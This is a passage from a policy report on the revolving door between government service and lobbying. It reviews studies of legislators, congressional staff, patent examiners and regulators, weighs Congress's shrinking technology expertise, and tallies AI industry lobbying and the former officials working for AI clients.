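- **The people compared.** Egerod could compare senators with their own record over many years. Kim compared each member's last term with the one before, and only about 34 of the retirees became lobbyists.

Kim also tried to correct for possible differences between members who chose to retire and those who lost. Some members had promised voters that they would serve only a few terms. Reaching that limit made them more likely to retire but presumably did not make them more attractive to lobbying firms. The approach is sensible, but with so few retirees, the results could depend heavily on a handful of careers.

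A third study, Shepherd and You's *Exit Strategy* (2019), looked mainly at congressional staff but also checked members who later became lobbyists. It found no clear effect on how much these members got done between 2001 and 2014. Shepherd and You's explanation is that members are already well known and have less need to prove themselves than young staff do.

The evidence on legislators' effort points in three directions, and none of the results is strong enough to settle the question. Egerod's finding on votes is stronger, because the same senators' voting changed abruptly when the display account predicts it should. That finding applies to the Senate, and Kim's results are a good reason not to assume that it holds in the House.

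### Staff who become lobbyists

Congressional staff do much of the work of drafting bills and meeting outside groups. Shepherd and You doubt that many of them trade favours for jobs. A patent examiner can grant a patent alone, but Congress decides collectively, and a staffer's boss would not want voters to think that a lobbying firm was getting favours in her name. It is easier for a staffer to choose how hard to work, and on which issues, than to trade favours.

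Shepherd and You collected the pay records of congressional personal and committee staff from 2001 to 2014 and identified 4,520 who later registered as lobbyists. Because they could not see what each staffer had done, they compared members' offices. Their main measure was a score for how far a member's bills advanced through Congress, with more weight for important bills. In the House, the same member scored higher and sponsored more bills in Congresses when her office employed more future lobbyists. They found no such link in the Senate.

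The effect is much smaller than Shepherd and You say. They report that a typical increase in the number of future lobbyists goes with a score 20% higher. Their estimate is 0.0317 on a logarithmic scale, which means that one more future lobbyist goes with a score about 3% higher. What they call a typical increase is only 0.34 of a person, so it goes with a rise of about 1%. They reached 20% by this calculation:

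0.34 × e^0.0317 ≈ 0.35, and 0.35 ÷ 1.7 (the average score) ≈ 20%

If future lobbyists made no difference at all, the estimate would be 0 instead of 0.0317, and the same calculation would still give 20%.

Shepherd and You's example has the same problem. John Carter, a Republican congressman from Texas, employed four future lobbyists in the Congress that ended in January 2005 and two in the next. His score fell from 2.23 to 0.17, and he sponsored four bills, down from seven. Shepherd and You suggest that his score would have stayed about the same if the two had not left, but at 3% each, losing them would have lowered it only to about 2.1. Lerner (2019), in *The Evolving Revolving Door Between Congress and the Lobbying Industry*, repeats the example for a general audience.

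Even a 3% difference could show how staff respond to the prospect of a lobbying job. If they work harder to impress employers, the difference should be largest just before they leave, and only when they can plan their departure. Shepherd and You therefore separated cases in which the member had died, lost an election, resigned in a scandal or sought another post. There, offices with departing future lobbyists were no more productive than usual. When staff could choose when to leave, their last term was clearly more productive than earlier ones.

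This supports the display account, though not conclusively, because a member who is ill, facing a scandal or fighting for her seat is likely to pass fewer bills whatever her staff do. Shepherd and You also followed staff who moved between offices, and again found that future lobbyists were associated with more productive offices. They do not treat this as proof of causation, because people who change offices may differ from those who stay.

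Future lobbyists also seem to affect what an office works on. Shepherd and You divided bills into 20 subjects and found that House offices with more future lobbyists sponsored more bills on health, the environment and domestic commerce. Health and commerce are among the subjects that lobbying clients care about most. The study found no such increase for technology. With 20 tests, one result might look significant by chance, so three are suggestive, but any one could be due to chance.

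To study access, Shepherd and You also counted the contacts that lobbyists for foreign governments reported between 2007 and 2010. House offices that employed people who later joined lobbying firms had more contact with lobbying firms. The increase was about twice as large for contacts with staff as for contacts with the member, so the staff themselves probably helped arrange it. The link was much weaker in the Senate.

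This is a problem for the access account, which predicts that officials won't change their behavior while in office. A staffer who expects to sell her contacts has a reason to build them up beforehand. But the cause could run the other way, because a firm is more likely to offer a job to a staffer it already meets often.

Congress gets more work from ambitious staff, but they may focus on subjects that have paying clients. A committee that needs someone to spend six months studying how an agency tests algorithms might struggle to interest a staffer who hopes to lobby on health.

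### Patent examiners and the law firms that hire them

The US Patent and Trademark Office decides which inventions get legal protection and how broad that protection is. Its decisions affect technology companies directly, although it does not supervise their conduct. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million decisions on patent applications to the examiners who made them, then traced which examiners left to work for law firms that file applications.

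Many patent examiners have a strong financial reason to leave. After two years, an examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000, while a former examiner with a law degree can start at up to $160,000 in a private firm. Law firms advertise how many former examiners they employ. Supervisors formally review junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the review as mostly a rubber stamp.

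The patent office sends each application to a unit specialising in the technology, and the choice of examiner within the unit is close to random, so examiners cannot simply pick easy applications from firms they like. Their correspondence prominently shows the name of the law firm, but not that of the company behind the invention. For example, the cover sheet for Google's 1998 application to patent PageRank, its method of ranking web pages, shows the name of the law firm Harrity & Snyder but not Google's.

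Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how patent examiners treated the firms that later hired them with how the same examiners treated other firms, allowing for some firms being better at getting patents. Examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, depending on how many such differences the analysis allowed for. The table gives the results in percentage points.

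| Applications | Extra chance of a patent, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Any application handled by an examiner who later joined a law firm | 4.5 to 4.6 |
| From the firm that later hired the examiner | a further 8.5 to 11.9 |
| From another firm in the same postcode as that firm | a further 4.2 to 7.5 |
| From another firm elsewhere in the same city | a further 1.0 to 3.4 |

The last estimate is small enough that it might be zero on some versions of the test. In the data, an average of 63 of every 100 applications result in a patent. By the other estimates, an examiner who will later join a law firm might grant about 68 of 100 similar applications, and between 76 and 80 if they came from his future employer.

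Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patents that examiners granted to their future employers received between 21% and 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common measure of quality. This is evidence against a likely alternative explanation, that examiners admire a firm for its good applications and so both approve them and apply for a job there. If that were the reason, the patents should be at least as valuable as others.

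Those patents were also broader. A patent's claims define what others may not copy, and an examiner usually makes the applicant narrow them by adding qualifications, which lengthens the shortest independent claim by about 65 words on average. When the examiner later joined the applicant's law firm, the increase was 12 to 14 words smaller.

Patent examiners' extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in years of weak growth, when law firms had few posts to offer. Examiners who later left for law firms also tended to take jobs near the universities they had attended, and while still in office they granted more patents to firms in those areas. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference. All the examiners had chosen their universities before they saw any applications, so the quality of a firm's work cannot explain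 the pattern.

I find this the most convincing evidence that a future job changes official decisions. It partly supports the bargain account, because examiners were most lenient towards the firm that later hired them. But they were also at least half as lenient towards nearby firms that didn't hire them. That suggests a general wish to stay on good terms with possible employers, which is closer to the display account, except that the examiners were showing sympathy instead of toughness. The extra leniency towards the actual employer could reflect an understanding between the two, or the examiner may simply have known which firm was likely to offer a job. Tabakovic and Wollmann think no explicit deal is necessary, since someone about to ask for a job will avoid annoying the potential employer.

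The examiners who left generally did work at least as good as their colleagues'. The patents they granted received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, excluding patents granted to future or possible employers. This matches the display account's prediction about effort, and it is one reason Tabakovic and Wollmann do not recommend banning such jobs. The patent office might lose good examiners if it closed off the careers that attract them.

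The direct effect on technology is limited. Examiners who later joined law firms handled only 7% of the applications, and only some of those came from the firms that hired them. The examiners were lenient towards law firms, so a technology company gains only if it happens to use a firm that examiners want to join. An examiner usually decides alone, many times a year, and the applicant knows who decided, so we should expect smaller effects in an agency where a team makes each decision and senior officials review it.

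### Communications commissioners

Two older studies concern the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasters and telephone companies. The political scientists William Gormley, in 1979, and Jeffrey Cohen, in 1986, examined how commissioners with ties to the broadcasting industry voted. Later researchers differ in how they describe the two studies' results.

According to Kim, Gormley found that commissioners who had worked for broadcasters tended to support the industry, but that the difference was small after he accounted for political party. Emery and Faccio report only his finding that an industry background made favourable decisions more likely. They say Cohen found such a background unimportant. Kim, however, says that Cohen's commissioners with broadcasting jobs supported the industry less than others did until their last term, when their support increased. *Closing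 the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) cites both Gormley's and Cohen's studies as showing no bias towards industry.

None of these descriptions suggests a large effect over a commissioner's whole time in office. Only Kim mentions the rise in support in the last term, which is the finding most relevant to future jobs. It resembles Egerod's result for senators and could reflect either a bargain or a display of sympathy. But the commission has only a few members at a time, so one or two careers can change the result. The studies also predate the commercial internet, so they are weak evidence about how commissioners treat technology companies today.

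Meredith Attwell Baker's move to Comcast, described earlier, shows why it is hard to tell whether the prospect of a private job influences an official's decisions. A commissioner votes on a few large matters, each with its own history, so there are no near-identical cases to compare them with. Patent examiners are unusual among technology regulators because they decide many similar cases.

### Officials who hold down their own pay

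Most studies identify officials who want private jobs by seeing who later takes one. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found a way to detect this interest while officials are still in government. Senior federal officials whose basic pay reaches a set level, which was $172,400 in 2021, may not contact their former agency on anyone's behalf for a year after leaving. An official who hopes to lobby her old agency therefore has a reason to keep her pay just below that level.

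Kalmenovitz and colleagues used almost 22 million yearly pay records from 2004 to 2021 to look for unusual numbers of people just below the pay threshold. They found this bunching in 33 of the 166 agencies they could test. In those agencies, about half of the officials whose pay would otherwise have landed just above the threshold seem to have stayed below it, giving up as much as $6,400 a year. These officials did this mainly by missing promotions and accepting smaller raises. Their bonuses, which do not count towards the threshold, did not shrink.

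Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, were exempt from the pay rule until April 2014, so the agency provides a good test of the rule's effect. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found no cluster of SEC staff below the limit before the exemption ended, and a clear one afterwards. When they repeated the full analysis with a false limit $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed a cluster.

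Officials who had been just below the limit were also more likely to leave government. Those who left had about a 0.4% chance of becoming a registered lobbyist, which is very low but twice the average of 0.2%. Many of these officials probably wanted other private jobs that involve dealing with their former agency, such as jobs in law firms.

In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found the same behaviour in Congress. A 2007 law barred staff who had earned at least 75% of a member's salary, a threshold that would now be $130,500, from contacting their former employers in Congress for a year. Staff pay then began to cluster below the threshold. Legislators usually set their own staff's pay, so they may be helping their staff keep their lobbying prospects open.

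Officials who want a private job later do not necessarily do their current one differently. As one piece of evidence that some do, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that agencies with a cluster below the limit imposed about nine fewer rules than other agencies and less paperwork on companies. This is weak evidence because the two groups do different work. The agencies with clusters include several that regulate banks and markets, while those without them include the Environmental Protection Agency and the Social Security Administration.

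The evidence from the SEC is better. When the exemption ended in 2014, lawyers already paid above the limit could no longer contact the commission for a year after leaving, which made them less useful to private employers. Those lawyers then increased their enforcement work relative to colleagues below the limit. If they had previously been tough to impress law firms, worse job prospects should have made them less active. Their increased activity suggests that the possibility of a private job had been making them more lenient, which fits both the bargain account and the idea that officials display sympathy.

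This could be consistent with the research, cited by Tabakovic and Wollmann, that found law firms tended to hire the SEC's tougher lawyers. Firms may pick the toughest applicants even if the hope of leaving for a private job makes the average SEC lawyer a little more cautious about bringing cases.

The pay study covers most of the federal government, but its detailed evidence on enforcement comes from a financial regulator. It also concerns only well-paid officials. The junior patent examiners who favoured their future employers earned far less than the limit, so this rule gave them no reason to behave differently.

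## Whether legislatures have the staff and knowledge to oversee technology

A legislature can oversee technology companies badly even if none of its members wants to work for one. Its committees may have too few staff, or staff who can't tell whether a company has answered its questions. The US Congress cut its own expertise deeply in 1995 and has only partly replaced it. Researchers need a way to tell good oversight from bad before they can judge how much these shortages matter and how much the revolving door adds to the problem.

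### Measuring oversight

LegiStorm counted 904 House hearings in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before, and 897 Senate hearings, up from 614. A new president had just taken office, and the Senate holds hearings on his nominees, so its increase does not show that senators watched agencies more closely.

For *How Are Politicians Informed*, Ban, Park and You collected records of 74,082 congressional hearings held between 1960 and 2018. Leaving nominations aside, they classed a hearing as oversight or investigation if a short description of it contained a word such as "oversight", "investigation", "impact" or "information". Some shortcut is necessary with so many hearings, but this one would count a hearing on the impact of AI on small businesses as oversight even if no one mentioned an agency.

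Park has used transcripts to score how far members' statements convey political messages rather than seek information. A low score suggests that a member wanted to learn something, but she may still have asked the wrong question or missed an evasive answer.

Ban and colleagues scored witnesses by counting words associated with analysis in House testimony from 1997 onwards. Government officials and researchers used these words most, and private citizens and religious groups least. In testimony of average length (1,923 words), an official used about 32 more of them than a citizen did. The count measures vocabulary more than usefulness. An engineer who reveals that her employer hid a failed safety test may use fewer analytical words than the company's prepared statement.

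Counts of laws passed, such as Kistner's, give a law that an industry drafted for itself the same weight as one that restrains it. They also leave out cases where a committee corrects an agency with a letter.

The number of errors caught and corrected is the measure closest to the purpose of oversight. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, credits its work with $62.7 billion in financial benefits and 1,295 other improvements in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* by its acting head, Brown (2026). The GAO does this counting itself, and the money comes mostly from areas with huge budgets, such as health insurance and defence. Correcting an agency's failure to notice a dangerous AI system may save the Treasury nothing, and so add nothing to the $62.7 billion. The totals also leave out errors that nobody found,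 and they could rise because oversight improved or because agencies got worse.

Feinstein's study of repeated infractions, described earlier, avoids some of this because it compares similar errors with and without a hearing. But it covers only recorded infractions. No measure is good enough to use alone, and none was designed for technology.

### Fewer committee staff, modest pay

Committee staff prepare hearings, find witnesses and read what agencies send. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted staff from the House's telephone directories, which may miss some staff and include others who have left.

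| House staff | 1977 | 1994 | 1995 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees | 1,891 | 1,947 | 1,258 | 1,170 |
| Members' own offices | 6,556 | 7,284 | 6,502 | 6,680 |
| Party leaders' offices | 62 | 112 | 125 | 188 |
| Administrative offices | 271 | 521 | 818 | 1,190 |

A new Republican majority cut committee staff by 35% in 1995, and the number has never recovered. Members' offices are about as large as they were in 1977, but fewer of their staff work in Washington. The average office had 9.5 staff in Washington in 1977 and 8.4 in 2023, while the number in its home district rose from 5.4 to 6.7. Leaders' staff tripled over the same period. The Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles health and energy as well as technology, had 88 staff in 2023, eight fewer than in 2014.

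According to Awan's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, House staffing began to fall again in 2025 because budgets had stayed flat after an increase in 2023. Awan, whose company sells data on congressional staff, found that the number of the most common entry-level posts in members' offices fell from 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Interns now do more of that work, and more than 5,750 worked in members' offices in 2025. Only 13% of interns since 2009 have stayed or come back.

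The median congressional staffer earned $74,357 in 2025, before any year-end bonus, according to LegiStorm. A House legislative assistant, who may cover several policy subjects, earned $78,605 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member and Committee Offices, 2024*. As described earlier, former aides who lobby bring in several times that much revenue for their firms.

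### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had its own technology analysts in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), created by a 1972 law. OTA produced 750 assessments, papers and other materials on subjects such as climate change and President Reagan's missile defence plans, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 2007). Only committees could request a study. Between 1990 and 1995 the House committees on energy and commerce and on science asked for 55, and the Small Business Committee asked for one. OTA's staff also helped committees work out which scientists to believe when experts disagreed.

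The Republicans who took over the House in 1995 had promised to shrink the government. They started with Congress and cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment. Critics had also complained that the office's studies took too long to help with a bill. In its last year, the office had a budget of about $22 million and a staff of about 200 according to the American Institute of Physics, or about 150 according to the American Physical Society.

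Rush Holt, a physicist and Democratic congressman from New Jersey, tried to bring OTA back in the 2000s. In 2007 the House and Senate spending committees chose instead to give the GAO a small sum for technology studies. *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* (Behrens, 2019) reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million in May 2019 to reopen OTA. Congress did not enact the funding. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount. Late that year the office of Mark Takano, the California Democrat who led the request, told Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) that he planned to reintroduce a bill. OTA's last budget was about $46 million in 2025 prices, so $6 million would cover roughly an eighth of it.

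The GAO has taken over part of the work. It set up a science and technology team in 2019, and by March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). GAO also gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. By April 2026, Brown's list had 44 assessments, including some in progress. Eight are about AI, and three of those cover how developers train generative AI, how companies sell it, and how it affects people and the environment.

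The GAO's 2027 budget request would pay for 3,210 full-time posts, 10% fewer than at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. At least 95% of its resources go to work that Congress has requested or ordered. Its technology team can therefore help committees with problems they have already identified, but has little time to look for others.

Congress also gets expertise from TechCongress, a nonprofit that places engineers and scientists in congressional offices as fellows. By the end of 2025, 35 of its 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff, according to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). It placed 15 fellows in January 2026 and has placed nearly 140 since 2015. Congress has 535 voting members, so most of their offices have never had a TechCongress fellow.

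Kornberg and Kinsella (2023) report in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* that in a 2016 survey, 81% of senior congressional staff called good nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24% were very satisfied with what they had. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that in a more recent survey, the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024), the share of senior staff who were very satisfied rose between 2022 and 2024 on all eight measures of capacity, including access to nonpartisan expertise. But only 138 of the more than 2,700 people invited took part, about 5%, and the people who answer such surveys may be the ones who feel best about Congress.

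### Lobbyists as extra staff

Lobbyists can help a legislative office that is short of time. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists help legislators pursue goals they already have, rather than trying to buy votes or change minds. A legislator cares about more subjects than she and her staff have time for, so lobbyists supply research, speeches, draft amendments and news of how colleagues will vote. She accepts because the work advances something she already wanted. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them.

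Suppose an office has 100 hours a week for policy work and always gives a fifth of its effort to AI. A lobbyist who shares the member's views does 20 hours of research and speechwriting on AI that the office's staff would otherwise have done. The office now has the equivalent of 120 hours, so its work on AI rises only from 20 hours to 24. The other 16 hours go to subjects the lobbyist doesn't care about.

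Lobbyists do better if their help depends on the office's own effort, like a grant that matches what the recipient spends. If the lobbyist adds one hour for every hour the staff spend on AI, the staff still spend 20 hours on it, but the total is now 40. The lobbyist again gives 20 hours, but this time all of them go to AI. The member may even move staff from other subjects to take advantage of the offer. Hall and Deardorff think that lobbying usually resembles a matching grant, because a lobbyist can write an amendment but only a member can propose it.

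On this account, a lobbyist can have a large effect without changing anyone's opinion or vote, which would help explain why studies of votes find so little effect. It also explains why legislators make time for think tanks and campaign groups that have no money to give them.

This kind of help should be worth more to a thinly staffed office. Twenty hours of help adds 20% to the capacity of an office with 100 hours of its own, and 40% to one with 50. Hall and Deardorff don't make this point, but it follows from their assumption that effort is scarce. They expect lobbyists to favour the allies who can achieve most, such as committee leaders, who have more professional staff and control the agenda, so the weakest offices may not attract the most lobbyists.

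Staff cuts leave ordinary members more dependent on outside help. A member who wants to question an AI company closely can turn to university researchers or campaign groups, but members who support the company can usually get help from better-funded sources.

### Who testifies, and what they bring

Hearings are the public part of this exchange. Of the witnesses in Ban and colleagues' data, 25% were federal officials, 17% came from business, about 8% came from universities and think tanks, and 1.3% were lawyers and lobbyists. Companies mostly send their own people, so hearing records seldom show what lobbyists did to arrange or prepare the testimony. Business witnesses are more prominent than usual before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

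The number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its 1970s peak. Ban and colleagues suggest several reasons, including fewer subcommittees, stronger party leaders and the time members spend raising money.

Their main tests cover House hearings about legislation, not oversight, so they bear on this subject only indirectly. Committees gave more witness places to officials, researchers and corporations when they had no particular bill to consider. Once there was a bill, they turned to unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could tell legislators who would support or oppose it. Individual companies are therefore best represented while legislators are still learning about a subject. That stage may matter most for AI, since few legislators arrive with settled views on it.

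Party conflict also affects who gets invited. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share of researchers rose by about 2 points. The drop in officials came on subjects that the president cared about. Ban and colleagues explain that a majority wants officials' knowledge but does not want to give a rival president's staff a platform. If the pattern holds for AI, House committees will call fewer officials to hearings on AI bills when the president's rivals control the House. However, other research shows that investigations of the executive branch become more common in such periods.

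Their most useful result for judging capacity comes from comparing the two House committees that had used OTA most with the others, before and after it closed in 1995. The share of researchers among the two committees' witnesses fell by at least 24% relative to other committees, and the drop lasted for years, although committees that lost their in-house experts might have been expected to invite more outside ones. Researchers had made up 7.3% of witnesses before the closure, so the drop was at least about 1.8 percentage points.

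This makes sense if staff need expertise to find experts. In a study for Harvard's Belfer Center, congressional staff, scientists and lobbyists described committee staff as the people who judge technical information and know whom to call. But Ban and colleagues' evidence comes from only two committees. Both also got new Republican chairs in 1995, who may have wanted fewer academics for their own reasons. All committees lost staff that year, and the comparison accounts for this only if the general cut affected the two committees no more than the rest.

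### How departures weaken the committees

An aide might spend three years learning how companies test AI models and which agency is responsible for what, then leave for a lobbying firm. Her replacement starts with almost none of that knowledge and has six weeks to prepare for a hearing. The former aide is the person best placed to help, but she now works for clients. The help that Hall and Deardorff describe has become more valuable to the office, partly because she left.

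More people move from Congress to lobbying than the other way. In 2025, 866 members and staff left Congress for lobbying or related work, according to LegiStorm's fuller count, which replaces the one given earlier. That was 60% more than in 2024 and the highest number LegiStorm has recorded. Only 125 lobbyists moved into Congress. Lobbyists who make that move bring knowledge of their industry, and probably some of its assumptions.

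Even so, lobbying can account for only part of the turnover. Even if all 866 had come from the House, they would have been only about 9% of its staff, but many came from the Senate. LegiStorm attributes much of the 2025 turnover among House Republicans' staff to jobs in the new administration. In *Despite improvement, last year's staff turnover was still among the House's worst*, Hetrick (2023) blames the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol for a 55% rise in House turnover from 2020 to 2021.

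Higher pay may help to keep staff. In 2022 the House raised members' office budgets by 21% and set a minimum staff salary of $45,000, and retention improved by 8%. The worst of the pandemic was also passing, so the raise may not explain all of the improvement, and turnover was still the second worst since at least 2001. The *Congressional Capacity Brief*, which draws on surveys of nearly 800 staff in 2017 and 2019, attributes a lack of policy experience to turnover and also describes staff as overworked and underpaid. A ban on lobbying would not reduce the workload. It might also discourage able people from taking the job, if they accept low pay now because they expect better pay later.

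### Would oversight be weak without the revolving door?

There is a good case that Congress would struggle to oversee technology even if its members never became lobbyists. Party leaders closed the Office of Technology Assessment and cut committee staff to keep a campaign promise, which they had reason to do without any prospect of lobbying jobs. Party conflict keeps knowledgeable officials away from hearings, and leaders can stop a bill even if a committee understands it well. Even AI developers can't fully predict what a new model will do, so oversight would still be hard for a committee with twice the staff.

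The revolving door may still make each of these problems worse, and an industry that benefits from an ill-informed Congress has little reason to want a better-informed one. A committee without its own experts will often rely on the industry's figures, so ignorance can favour companies just as much as career ambition does. Evidence that oversight leans towards industry would therefore not show which of the two is to blame.

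Comparing the same members' questions in different hearings would give better evidence. If a member who later joins a technology company asks it easier questions in her last term, but questions drug companies and banks as sharply as before, the prospect of the job probably explains the change. If her questions are equally poor in every hearing, she probably lacks staff help.

The cooling-off laws that Fisman and colleagues studied could provide another test, because they changed legislators' career prospects but not staff numbers. Researchers could check whether committees in those states called more independent witnesses, or followed up more often on agencies' promises, after the laws took effect. If more offices want a TechCongress fellow than can have one, researchers could also test the effect of expertise, because the offices that narrowly missed out would be a fair comparison for those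 that got a fellow.

Germany offers a rougher comparison. Its lower house, the Bundestag, has had a technology assessment office since 1990, which a research institute in Karlsruhe runs under contract. Members from all the parliamentary groups choose its subjects, which makes it harder for a new majority to dismiss it as the other side's office, although OTA closed despite its evenly split board. By April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the office had given the Bundestag's research committee a study of what such models could do. Germany's waiting periods apply to members of the government, so ordinary members of the Bundestag can go straight into lobbying.

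If legislatures oversee technology poorly mainly because they lack staff and knowledge, German committees should ask better-informed questions about AI than American ones do. German committees should be just as gentle with companies if the main reason is that politicians hope for later jobs in industry. Other differences would complicate the comparison, since the governing parties normally hold a majority in the Bundestag and have little wish to embarrass their own ministers, and much of the law on AI comes from the European Union.

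For now, at least in Congress, there is stronger evidence that weak oversight of technology comes from a lack of staff and expertise than from politicians' lobbying careers. The OTA study measured how committees' behavior changed after they lost expertise. No comparable study shows that former members' lobbying jobs changed how a committee dealt with technology companies, and the clearest effects of future jobs have been found among patent examiners, who decide alone. But hiring more staff at the same pay would also give lobbying firms more people to recruit, so Congress would probably have to raise salaries too to keep the added expertise.

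## Former politicians, lobbying and the making of AI policy

Congress has few AI experts, and companies in almost every industry now pay people to explain the subject to it. Some of these people are former members of Congress, who work for copyright owners, law firms with AI clients, data centre developers and groups that want stricter safety rules. In Britain, former ministers have gone to work for the AI companies themselves. The biggest fight so far has been over whether the US federal government should stop states from regulating AI, and the companies that want this have not yet persuaded Congress.

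### How many lobbyists, and how much money

Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 people who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Because many lobbyists have several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted pairs of lobbyists and clients, which rose from 1,672 to 6,110 over the same period. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 82% of the pairs in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

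The count gives the same weight to a hospital chain's lobbyist who mentioned AI once as to someone who works full time for OpenAI. It also misses people who wrote "energy infrastructure" on the form when they were lobbying about data centres.

Spending is harder to add up because the published totals measure different things. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* totals the fees that lobbying firms reported on filings that mention AI, and Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) reports a later count of the same kind. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) and, for Meta, Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) instead report what companies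 spend on federal lobbying on all subjects.

| Period | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Almost $130 million | Lobbying firms' fees on filings that mention AI | Bloomberg Government |
| January to March 2026 | Over $53 million | Lobbying firms' AI-related fees | Oprysko |
| January to March 2026 | $20 million | All lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations | Issue One |
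| July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million | All lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | POGO |
| July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | All lobbying by Meta | Gold |

The first two rows are not from the same series. Oprysko reports that the $53 million was 36% more than a year earlier, which would put the first quarter of 2025 at about $39 million. But Bloomberg Government called a lower figure, $37.2 million for the last quarter of 2025, a record. The later count probably included more filings, so part of the apparent jump comes from the difference in counting.

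The growth rates are more reliable, since each compares two periods counted the same way. Fees in the last quarter of 2025 were 38% higher than a year before. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

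These sums are small beside the record $5.3 billion spent on all federal lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Lobbying Firms* (2026). They are also smaller than the industry's election spending. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to the industry's super PACs and groups that do not name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

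Much AI lobbying has nothing to do with regulation. Coretsu, a start-up that wants to sell AI tools to the government, paid five firms $610,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than any client except Microsoft. Oprysko found over 100 organisations that had hired lobbyists on AI for the first time, some to seek government contracts and others mainly to learn what was coming.

Some of the lobbying money comes from groups that want tighter control of AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as Nvidia. The association that collects royalties for songwriters paid registered lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did. POGO notes that some AI companies also favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, overlooked both the music industry and these companies when he told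 POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

### What the disclosures cannot show

Lobbyists do not have to divide a client's payment by subject. If a company pays a firm $60,000 for work on taxes, trade and AI, Bloomberg Government's method counts all $60,000 as AI-related. It also leaves out what companies spend on in-house lobbyists, so the $130 million estimate could be too high or too low.

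Adding a company's reported lobbying total to the fees it paid outside firms would count those fees twice, because companies are supposed to include them in their totals. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, OpenAI reported spending $1.02 million and paid four outside firms $330,000, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government.

A lobbying filing need not state the lobbyist's position, as Goodlatte's July report showed. OpenAI paid the law firm DLA Piper $50,000 that quarter to lobby on AI legislation, regulation and oversight. That description would fit a campaign for or against strict testing rules.

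Some of this work goes unreported. Forbes Tate Partners, one of the 20 lobbying firms that earned most from AI in 2025, also advises TurbineOne, a defence AI company, on its messaging. The firm has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the public can't see the fee. Tanglis and O'Grady describe another gap in disclosure at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which has great influence over how data centres connect to the power grid. Rich Glick, a former chairman of the commission, has a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition in rule discussions at PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market for much of the eastern United States. Those discussions do not appear in lobbying data.

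### Former members who work for industry

Goodlatte is the easiest former member to follow because he has registered. His firm signed two *Lobbying Reports* on the same day in July 2026. One covers theme parks. The other covers the publishers' association's subjects, which are copyright, AI and government regulation of scientific journals, and shows that he and a colleague lobbied the White House science office as well as Congress. congress.wiki's *Association of American Publishers*, which draws on the filings, puts the association's recent spending at about $200,000, and its *The Walt Disney Company* gives a similar figure for Disney. Goodlatte did not reply when Bloomberg Government asked him about this work.

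Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican and former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, left the Senate in January 2023 and joined DLA Piper to lead its health policy consulting. His link to OpenAI, a client of the firm, is weaker than critics sometimes suggest, because working at the same firm as OpenAI's lobbyists does not mean he lobbies for the company.

A better documented link involves a former aide, Tony Samp, who heads DLA Piper's AI policy practice. He used to advise Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and was the founding director of the Senate AI Caucus. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* names Samp as a lobbyist for OpenAI. The bills mentioned in OpenAI's filings include Heinrich's CREATE AI Act, which would give academic researchers access to computing power and data. OpenAI may have supported the bill or only followed its progress, but it hired someone who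 had worked for the sponsor, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that clients pay a good deal for such ties.

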